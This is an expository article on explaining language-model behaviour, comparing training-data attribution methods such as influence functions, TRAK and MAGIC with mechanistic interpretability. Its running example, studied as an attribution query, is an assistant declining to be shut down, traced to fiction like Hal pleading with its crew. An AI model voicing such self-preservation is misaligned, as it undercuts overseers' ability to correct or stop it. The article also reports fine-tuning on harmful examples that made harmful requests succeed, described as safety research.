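# Training-data attribution and mechanistic interpretability as explanations of model behavior

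## Two ways to explain why a model produced an output

Researchers use training-data attribution and mechanistic interpretability to try to explain the behavior of neural networks, particularly large language models. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behavior in terms of the internal parts that compute it.

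Suppose an assistant is told that its operators are about to shut it down, and it answers that it would prefer to continue existing. A data attribution researcher would search the training text for the stories or essays that made this answer more likely, while a mechanistic interpretability researcher would search the model for the components that computed the answer from the prompt. There is a case for preferring the data search, but judging that case requires some understanding of how training works and what each method measures.

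### From training text to a trained model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a passage of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how bad those probabilities are. For each token of training text, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

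Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining uses a huge, varied text corpus and gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behavior through narrower training, often on examples of good answers or on human ratings.

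Chance also plays a part. The parameters typically start from random values, and the examples arrive in a random order. Programmers control both with a number called the random seed. The whole process fits in two lines:

θ = A(D, s)
y = F(x, θ)

Here D is the training data, s is the seed, A is the training procedure, and θ is the set of parameters it produces. F is the computation the trained model performs on a prompt x, and y is the output.

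### Changing the data or changing the model's insides

Both research programs explain an output with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Data attribution changes the training data D and reruns the training procedure. Mechanistic interpretability keeps the data, seed and parameters fixed, changes an intermediate value inside F, and reruns the model on the prompt.

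Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that they share most of their techniques. In both, researchers can make a change and observe the result directly, or use less computation by estimating the result from gradients or a linear approximation. The direct method for data is leave-one-out retraining, in which a model trained on all the data is compared with one trained from scratch without one example. For internal parts, it is activation patching, which swaps values between two runs of the same model.

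Patching one component takes only a few runs of a trained model, whereas leaving out one example takes an entire training run. Doing this for each of the many millions of examples in a large corpus is infeasible for a large language model, so data attribution at scale depends on estimates.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Their idea was to avoid deleting an example outright and to ask how the trained parameters would shift if that example counted very slightly more. Calculus answers this without any retraining. For a training example z and a measured quantity f, the influence is

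$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Koh and Liang took f to be the loss on a test example. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) let f be any measurable quantity, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The query is the output whose origin one is tracing.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the loss L on the training example z. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which training on z moves the parameters. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so training on it barely moves them.

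The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Koh and Liang described it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The same pull moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because even a small move in a steep direction would worsen the fit to the rest of the data. The remaining factor, the gradient of f, converts the shift in parameters into a change in the output of interest.

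A positive influence means extra weight on z would raise f. Removing z from a set of n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −1/n times the influence.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, fit by least squares to the data 1, 2 and 6, with (x − θ)² as the loss on each data point x. The best fit is the mean, 3. Here f is θ.

- The gradient of f is 1.
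- The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so the inverse Hessian is 1/2.
- The gradient of the loss on the 6 is −2(6 − 3) = −6.

The influence of the 6 is −(1)(1/2)(−6) = 3. Removing it changes its weight by −1/3, so the predicted change in the answer is −1, from 3 to 2. Refitting to the remaining data, 1 and 2, gives 1.5.

The two answers differ because the formula is a linear approximation to a curve. If the 6 receives extra weight ε, the exact best fit is (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε). This curve has slope 3 at ε = 0, so the formula predicts 3 + 3ε. At ε = −1/3, which removes the 6, the exact answer is 1.5 but the formula gives 2. Removing the 6 reduces the curvature because less data constrains the answer, but the formula still divides by the curvature from all three points.

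More data shrinks this particular error. With n points, the formula recovers (n − 1)/n of the true change in this model, which is two thirds here and 99.9 percent with a thousand points. The example also favors the formula because its loss has a single lowest point and the fit is exactly at that point. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes both conditions, but training a large neural network generally guarantees neither.

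Koh and Liang also checked the formula against actual retraining on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that a simple linear classifier had got wrong. For each of the 500 training images with the most influence on it, they removed the image and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They used a classifier that tells 1s from 7s to show why the Hessian matters. Many training images of a 7 made the model less sure that a certain test image was a 7, but without the inverse Hessian, the calculation wrongly counted all of those 7s as helpful. Because influence differs from resemblance, a search for similar-looking training examples would not have found the same images.

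### Features, circuits and interventions

An internal explanation refers to the parts of a model that produced the output. As a language model processes text, it represents each token position by a long list of numbers, called activations. Most current models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Attention heads in each layer copy information from one position to another, and other blocks transform the information at a single position. Every component adds its output to a shared running total, so a researcher can remove or replace one contribution without changing that layer's other contributions.

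Individual neurons, the single numbers in a model's activations, often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person can name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a feature. Its activation must predict the presence of the concept, and strengthening or suppressing it must change the behavior associated with the concept. Researchers often find candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time.

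A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is built around the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text introduces a character called Vosk Tarrel, and "Vosk" appears again some paragraphs later. An attention head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token just before it, so the position of "Tarrel" is marked "preceded by Vosk". At the second "Vosk", the induction head attends to the position with the matching mark and copies the token there, so the model gives "Tarrel" a high probability. This works even if the name is absent from the training data, because the circuit relies on the repetition within the text.

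Activation patching tests such an explanation with three runs, as Zhang and colleagues describe. A clean run uses the original text. A corrupted run uses text that breaks the pattern, for instance by changing the first "Vosk" to "Lund", which lowers the probability of "Tarrel". A third run uses the corrupted text but restores the induction head's output from the clean run. If the probability of "Tarrel" recovers, that head carries the information. The experimenter can also delete the head's output during the clean run and see whether the prediction fails.

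A successful intervention shows that a part of the model matters, but not that it is the whole mechanism. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that steers it toward or away from refusing requests, but that other structures involved in refusal may remain undiscovered.

### Same data, different models; different data, same circuit

If the two counterfactuals really are distinct, it should be possible to hold one explanation fixed while the other varies.

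*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) contains an unusually clean example of how models trained on the same dataset can differ across seeds. The study fine-tuned image models to judge whether objects were the same or different. Every run began from identical pretrained parameters, so only the batching of the examples was random. Out of five seeds, one run of one model and two runs of another did substantially worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images.

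Data attribution has trouble explaining that gap, because the good and bad runs had the same data. The extent of the problem depends on what the method measures. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that some methods estimate what would happen on retraining with reshuffled data, while others estimate how each example affected one particular trained model, and that researchers often confuse the two. An average over many retrainings gives the same scores for the good run and the bad one. Scores computed from a single run's own parameters can differ between them, and a method that follows training step by step might even detect the effect of data order. But a ranked list of examples still wouldn't show what rule each model had learned.

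Looking inside a model can sometimes show how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple synthetic tasks that more than one rule could solve perfectly. They used attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. But disabling the patterns showed that some of them suppressed the rule they predicted, so an internal pattern can predict what a model will do without causing it.

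*PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The seed seems to make a difference mainly where the training data leaves a choice open. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that these cases are the ones that matter for safety, because two networks can do equally well on the training set, compute their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in new situations.

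In the reverse case, models trained on different datasets share a circuit. *The Same But Different* (2024) examined English and Chinese language models, including some trained independently on each language, and found evidence that they use the same circuit for grammatical processes the two languages share. Attribution would return English sentences for one model and Chinese sentences for the other, while a circuit diagram would look much the same for both. Here "the same circuit" has to mean the same algorithm, because Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the claim that separately trained models arrive at recurring computational patterns, but much weaker support for the claim that their internal representations match in detail.

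### The argument for preferring data attribution

Despite these differences, the two programs are compatible. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which introduced a wider audience to Grosse and colleagues' work on scaling up influence functions, called mechanistic interpretability "bottom-up" because it starts from individual units and small circuits. It described influence functions as part of a "top-down" approach, which starts from observable behavior and works toward the neurons and circuits responsible. Anthropic expected that the two "should meet in the middle". Some later work has tried to combine them directly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), for example, traces interpretable parts of a model back to the training data behind them and tests how that data affects the formation of circuits.

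An argument for preferring data attribution has to claim more than that. It needs three premises:

1. **Accuracy.** The scores correctly identify the training examples that made the output more likely.
2. **Reach.** The method works on behaviors of large models that circuit analysis cannot yet handle.
3. **Sufficiency.** Once the influential data is known, the output is explained, and the mechanism adds nothing that the explanation needs.

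Koh and Liang wrote that influence functions stay accurate even as the assumptions behind them weaken. Grosse and colleagues were more guarded, and acknowledged that for neural networks the scores had poorly matched the effects of retraining the model on altered data, which they were originally meant to estimate.

The premise about reach comes from Grosse and colleagues. They observed that circuit analyses typically concern small, simplified models, and that connecting them to the striking behaviors of large models would probably require reverse engineering a computation with many billions of parameters, which they called "a tall order". Anthropic likewise argued that working top-down has the advantage of letting researchers study reasoning and role-playing directly, since these appear only at large scale. The premise concerns the tools available in 2023, and progress in circuit analysis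 could overturn it even if data attribution stayed the same.

It is hard to find anyone who claims that training data alone is sufficient to explain a model's behavior. Biderman and colleagues come nearest. They consider it scientifically limited to ask why a finished model gave a certain output for a certain input, and would rather ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" But they want to study the whole training process, including internal mechanisms, and they count research on how induction heads form among the successes of this approach. Others more or less reject the sufficiency claim. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that data shapes a model's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations, so an explanation that skips the structure is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues call any single kind of attribution insufficient for understanding a model.

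Nobody, then, appears to defend the strong form of the argument, which combines all three premises. It is still worth testing, because each premise can hold or fail separately and a weaker conclusion may survive. If data attribution is accurate and works on large models but is not sufficient as an explanation, it would still be the best available evidence about some of those models' behaviors. If it is inaccurate, much less of the argument survives, because applying it to a large model is of little use when the top-ranked examples are not the ones that mattered.

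## Whether influence scores measure the real effect of training data

An influence score is accurate if it predicts what happens when someone changes the training data and retrains the model. Koh and Liang's scores did this for a linear classifier, but large neural networks usually don't meet the assumptions behind the formula.

### Why the formula fails in neural networks

The earlier example of fitting the data 1, 2 and 6 changes if the model has two parameters and predicts their sum. The best prediction is still 3, but any two parameters that add up to 3 produce it, so the loss has a line of lowest points. Training that starts from 0 and 0 ends at 1.5 and 1.5, while training that starts from 4 and 0 ends at 3.5 and −0.5. The curvature along the line is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse.

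A network with more parameters than training examples has many flat directions like this. Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. At that point the loss may still curve downward in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the predicted shift.

Researchers usually patch the formula in two ways. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a similar matrix that has no negative curvature. They also use damping, which adds a small constant λ to every curvature so that the formula never divides by zero. Grosse and colleagues did both. The patched formula always gives an answer, but it is no longer obvious what that answer estimates.

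Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. They measured agreement mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. In a network small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

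On MNIST, the correlation was lower still in larger networks. For the test image with the highest loss, it fell from 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the equivalent correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.69. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, they were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried.

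The ImageNet experiment also exposed a problem with using retraining to check influence scores. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes over all the data, without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images changed by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of leaving out one of 1.2 million images.

### What the scores do approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the scores fail to predict retraining, but argued that they accurately answer another question. They split the gap between the scores and retraining into five parts:

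- **Starting point.** The formula starts from the finished parameters, while retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different minimum.
- **Damping.** The added constant acts as a penalty on moving far from the finished parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** Further training improves the fit to all the other examples as well, which has nothing to do with the example removed.
- **Linear approximation.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response is a curve.
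- **Solver.** Software can only approximate the inverse Hessian of a large network.

The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the gap in every neural network they tested, including a small transformer. The linear approximation and the solver contributed much less. Bae and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that already includes the three large differences, and called it the proximal Bregman response function. If θₛ stands for the finished parameters, it is the θ that minimizes

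$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,F(x_i,\theta_s)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which is derived from the loss and measures the difference between two predictions, with zero meaning they match. For the loss used in language models, minimizing this term amounts to training on the same texts with the finished model's predictions as targets instead of the real next tokens. The second term rewards a higher loss on the example z, which simulates forgetting it. The last term keeps the parameters close to those of the finished model.

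When ε is zero, the finished model is already the best solution, wherever training stopped. Raising ε slightly shows how that model would change if it had to do worse on z while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. The calculation doesn't repeat any of the training. If an example mattered because it steered the model toward one solution early on, the calculation misses the example's largest effect because it starts from that solution.

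Bae and colleagues tested the reinterpretation by removing randomly chosen MNIST training examples one at a time and comparing the influence estimates with three benchmarks. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
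| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The rankings agreed less well than the table suggests, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet. Still, other researchers have adopted the reinterpretation. Barez and colleagues present it as a way to drop the unrealistic assumptions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the modified formula as exact for this response function.

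Bae and colleagues considered the new quantity good enough for jobs such as finding mislabeled examples, and it probably is. But the case for preferring data attribution depends on the top-ranked examples having made the behavior more likely during training. The effect of a small change at the end of training is only indirect evidence of that.

### Measuring the effect by retraining

Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT took a more direct approach and did the retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, picked a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a small classifier on it from scratch, and recorded how strongly the classifier favored the correct answer for each test image. They repeated this 300,000 times. Then, for each test image, they fitted a linear predictor of the result:

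predicted output = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over every training image i in the subset

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of image i. The fit included a penalty that pushes weights to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few training images.

On new random halves of the data, the predictions correlated at over 0.99 with the average result of retraining, even though training a network is far from a linear process. When Ilyas and colleagues removed 10 to 1,280 chosen images instead of random ones, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96. For around half of the 300 test images, the datamodel found a set of 250 or fewer training images whose removal should make the classifier mislabel the test image. Across all 300, retraining confirmed the predicted error for over 90 percent.

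The effect of training data is therefore measurable and close to additive, at least for small image classifiers. The method requires training many models, which was feasible here because each classifier took only 17 seconds to train, but is infeasible for large language models.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the idea into a test that works for any attribution method. To calculate the linear datamodeling score, a researcher follows four steps:

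1. Draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, and average it over many queries.

Removing a large group has a bigger effect than removing one example, so chance differences between training runs matter less. The test is also more objective than judging whether the top-ranked examples seem relevant. However, it measures the accuracy of predictions about random groups, so a method could do well and still rank the wrong examples highest.

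When Park and colleagues applied this test to neural networks, influence functions and other methods that need little compute did poorly. Their alternative, TRAK, is designed to approach the accuracy of datamodels with only a handful of trained models. It first replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained parameters and treats each example's gradient as a list of that example's features. Each list has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix, which shortens the lists while roughly preserving how similar they are to one another.

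The problem is now a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Statisticians already had a good estimate of how leaving out an example affects this kind of model. TRAK uses a simplified version of that estimate, averages the results over models trained on different random subsets, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues report that TRAK's accuracy is comparable to that of datamodels and that it uses, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

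Park and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short texts, then used TRAK and a keyword search to look for the texts from which it had learned new facts. The keyword search was much better at finding texts that stated those facts. But when they fine-tuned the model again without TRAK's top choices, its accuracy on the facts fell by 34 percent, more than twice the drop from removing the keyword search's choices or even the texts labeled as stating the facts. A model can evidently learn a fact partly from texts that do not state it, so the relevance of a top-ranked example is a poor guide to its effect.

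### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated the influence exactly instead of approximating it with a Hessian. Give every training example a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. The final output f is then a function of those weights. Because each training step builds on the one before, the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of f with respect to each weight:

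$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\left.\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i}\right|_{s_t\ \text{fixed}}$$

Here sₜ is the state of training after t steps, which consists of the parameters and any running averages that the optimizer keeps. The first factor is the effect of a single step on the final output, and the second is the direct effect of the example's weight on that step. MAGIC works backward from the last training step to the first and adds up the products. If an example affected training early on, its score includes everything that followed from that effect, unlike in the nudge that Bae and colleagues described.

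Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping a random 1 percent of the training data and retraining. On CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. Some of the difference may come from the test, because it concerned a single training run, while TRAK, one of the earlier methods, is designed to predict an average over many. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20 percent, because a linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, even when its slope is exact.

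These results hold only if the retraining uses the same random seed and training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom warn that finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then gives no scores for the data used in those steps.

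Computation is the larger obstacle. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 takes 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, are 20 to 100 times slower for one query, but their total time stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. MAGIC would need the equivalent of several pretraining runs to explain one output of a large language model in terms of its pretraining data. Both language-model experiments in the MAGIC paper used fine-tuning. The premise that influence scores are accurate therefore has good support for short training runs and a few queries, but its defenders most need support outside those conditions.

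### One model or every model the data could produce

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed to measure how a training example affected one specific model, a problem they call single-model attribution. They argue that earlier methods predict only the average effect over retrainings.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat a trained model as a random draw from all the models that the dataset could produce. They want attribution to predict how the whole distribution changes when the data changes. In one of their examples, removing a data point barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs, which a method that measures only the average would miss.

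Their objection to fixing the seed is mainly practical. Removing an example can push later examples into different batches, and training can be so chaotic that a tiny change leads to a different solution. MAGIC largely avoids both problems because it gives a removed example a weight of zero, which leaves its place in the batch empty, and its smoothness condition excludes the chaotic cases. Ordinary training has neither safeguard. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to discard, averaging the scores over ten seeds improved the retrained models more than using each seed's own scores.

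They also proved that, given long enough training with shrinking steps, the result of differentiating through the run converges to the influence function, apart from a component along the flat directions of the loss. The proof allows the loss to have many minima but requires training to converge to one of them. In their view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the output less than changing the random seed does, so single retrainings show almost no correlation with the influence functions' predictions. When they averaged over many seeds, the predicted and actual outputs correlated very well.

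Explaining why a deployed model gave a particular answer requires knowing the effect of training data on that model, while deciding what to leave out of the next training set requires knowing the effect on the models that set is likely to produce. Ilyas and Engstrom observe that a perfect single-model method could serve both purposes, because one could average its predictions over seeds.

### Tests on language models

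*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, reached a much more negative conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful training examples with 230 harmless ones. Harmful requests then succeeded against Llama 2 about 90 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent after training on harmless examples alone.

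The influence scores mostly failed to identify the harmful examples, even though these were clearly responsible for the model's behavior. For Llama 2, the best of the three influence methods ranked a harmful example as most influential only 7 percent of the time. In one case, a method traced the model's explanation of how to commit insider trading to a training example about recycling paper. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the query and on each training example, succeeded 98 percent of the time.

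Li and colleagues offered three explanations. First, damping can outweigh the curvature, which reduces the scores to a plain comparison of gradients. Second, it is hard to tell when a model has converged during fine-tuning. Third, the size of a change in parameters predicts the change in behavior poorly, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance. This last argument is weak because influence functions multiply the shift in parameters by the gradient of the output, so they account for the shift's direction as well as its size.

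Most of their tests checked whether the top examples belonged to the expected category, and TRAK's results on facts show that this can be misleading. This weakness doesn't explain the failure on harmful data, where the cause was known. But MAGIC later succeeded on another LoRA-tuned language model, which suggests that the approximations caused the failure, not the idea of attributing a language model's behavior to its data.

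The evidence on methods that need less computation is mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites Quirke and colleagues (2026), who found that EK-FAC and its simpler version, K-FAC, matched the effects of leaving out examples during fine-tuning better than TrackStar, another method for large models. It also cites Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who found that EK-FAC often performs about the same as comparing gradients with no curvature correction.

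Sindlinger and colleagues ran their own experiment on pretraining, and they established which data mattered before testing the scores. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every training sentence their filters identified as having it. They trained one small GPT-2-style model on the full data and another on the filtered data, using up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for these queries.

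Each grammatical query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version, then counted how many of the top ten had the property being tested. The best method reached 86 percent for sentences like the one about cars. The share was at most 51 percent for a pattern involving questions and another involving words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", it was only 30 percent, while a keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, it was at most 35 percent.

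Many of the other top-ranked sentences were somewhat related to the query. For grammar queries, they often contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Such sentences may have had a real influence, so a low figure does not necessarily mean the scores are wrong. But the filtered model was trained on sentences like these and still got the queries wrong, so they were not enough by themselves.

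The results for facts are harder to defend. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these fragments on a scaling step that inflates the scores of very short texts. Other sentences expressed the right relation about the wrong thing, such as the capital of Germany rather than France.

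Facts are also difficult to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and only 261 facts in the Wikipedia experiment passed the initial check. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed and small models, and larger models might give better results. In these experiments, though, typically about two of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a fact mentioned both halves of it.

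## What each approach has explained in large language models, and at what cost

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest networks anyone had tried were image models with 300 million parameters. Their study is the main evidence for the premise that data attribution works on behaviors too complex for circuit analysis.

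### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

The first obstacle was the inverse Hessian. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for the largest model it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, an approximation that rests on two simplifying assumptions. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, it treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. Each block then splits into two small matrices:

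$$G_\ell \approx A_\ell \otimes S_\ell$$

Here G is the block for layer ℓ of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which replaces the Hessian. A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ means every entry of A multiplies a full copy of S. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, but A and S have only a million each.

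The eigenvectors of A and S give a set of directions for the whole layer. EK-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction from sampled gradients, adds the damping constant, and divides by the sum. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster, but they measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retraining.

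The second obstacle was the need for a gradient from every candidate training sequence. One solution was to filter the text with TF-IDF, a keyword score that gives more weight to rare shared words, and calculate influence only for the sequences that scored well. This filtering takes little compute, but it can discard a passage that expresses the same idea as the query in different words. The other solution, query batching, calculates each training gradient once and compares it with dozens of queries. This made it feasible to search unfiltered text too, though only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

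### What the influential text had in common

In one query, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences, including one about Israeli coalition politics, shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next showed a man close to death in a desert. The larger model's sequences shared a theme with the answer but few of its words, although Hal's "I enjoy working with human beings" resembles the assistant's "I enjoy living and learning".

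Grosse and colleagues found that role-playing answers like this one were influenced mainly by examples or descriptions of similar behavior, which they took as evidence of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than for the link to the stories, because the same stories might rank highly whether the model learned from them to imitate a character or learned something closer to the character's goals.

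Anthropic also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. The ten English sequences that most influenced the English answer also influenced the Korean and Turkish answers, and this effect grew considerably with model size.

Influence roughly followed a power law, so most of it came from a small fraction of the data. But each sequence had far too little influence to account for a typical sentence of output, which suggests that the models were not reciting individual passages.

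The strangest finding was that a training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Text that names George Washington and then describes him as the first US president should therefore do little to help a model complete "The first US president was". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of failure directly by fine-tuning models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asking who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. The curse applies to facts learned in training, and models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. Because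 Berglund and colleagues controlled what the models learned in fine-tuning, those results are stronger evidence for the word-order finding than influence scores are.

The other findings have less support, partly because of limits that Grosse and colleagues acknowledged. They calculated influence on pretrained models, but a fine-tuned assistant wrote the shutdown answer, so the scores don't include whatever fine-tuning contributed. They also left out attention and included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. They expected their method to miss the formation of complex circuits during training.

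### Searching more of the pretraining data

Later work covered more text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced TrackStar and used it to search C4, a corpus of web text, for passages that influenced a model with eight billion parameters. TrackStar compares compressed gradients after correcting them for curvature and scaling them to the same length. It was better than earlier gradient methods at finding both passages that state a fact and passages that change the model's predictions. As in Park and colleagues' test of TRAK, a keyword search was still better at finding passages that state the fact, perhaps partly because matching words helps with fact questions. But Chang and colleagues found that the passages stating a fact and the passages influencing the answer overlapped more as models improved.

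In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining documents by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answered factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of factual questions but only 7 percent of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 37 percent and zero.

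Documents that influenced the models' answers to one reasoning question tended to influence their answers to others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, these documents often contained a formula or code for calculating slopes. This suggests that the models had learned a general procedure, which would be hard to establish from their answers alone, but it doesn't show what procedure they used when they answered.

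### When no single example matters

If influence is spread over many documents, removing any one of them may change nothing. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT tested this on image generators in an August 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*. According to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, they built each generator from many small components trained on different slices of the data. To see what the generator would have produced without a given image, they switched off every component trained on it. This removes the image's influence exactly, without retraining.

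Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any one piece of training data could cause in each generated image. They tested 24 generators, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The largest change shrank steadily as the training set grew. With the larger sets, they could often remove every image by an artist, or every photograph of a person, without changing the generated image. They found the same decline in a small-scale check with 1,282 separately trained models, and when they removed a constant fraction of the data.

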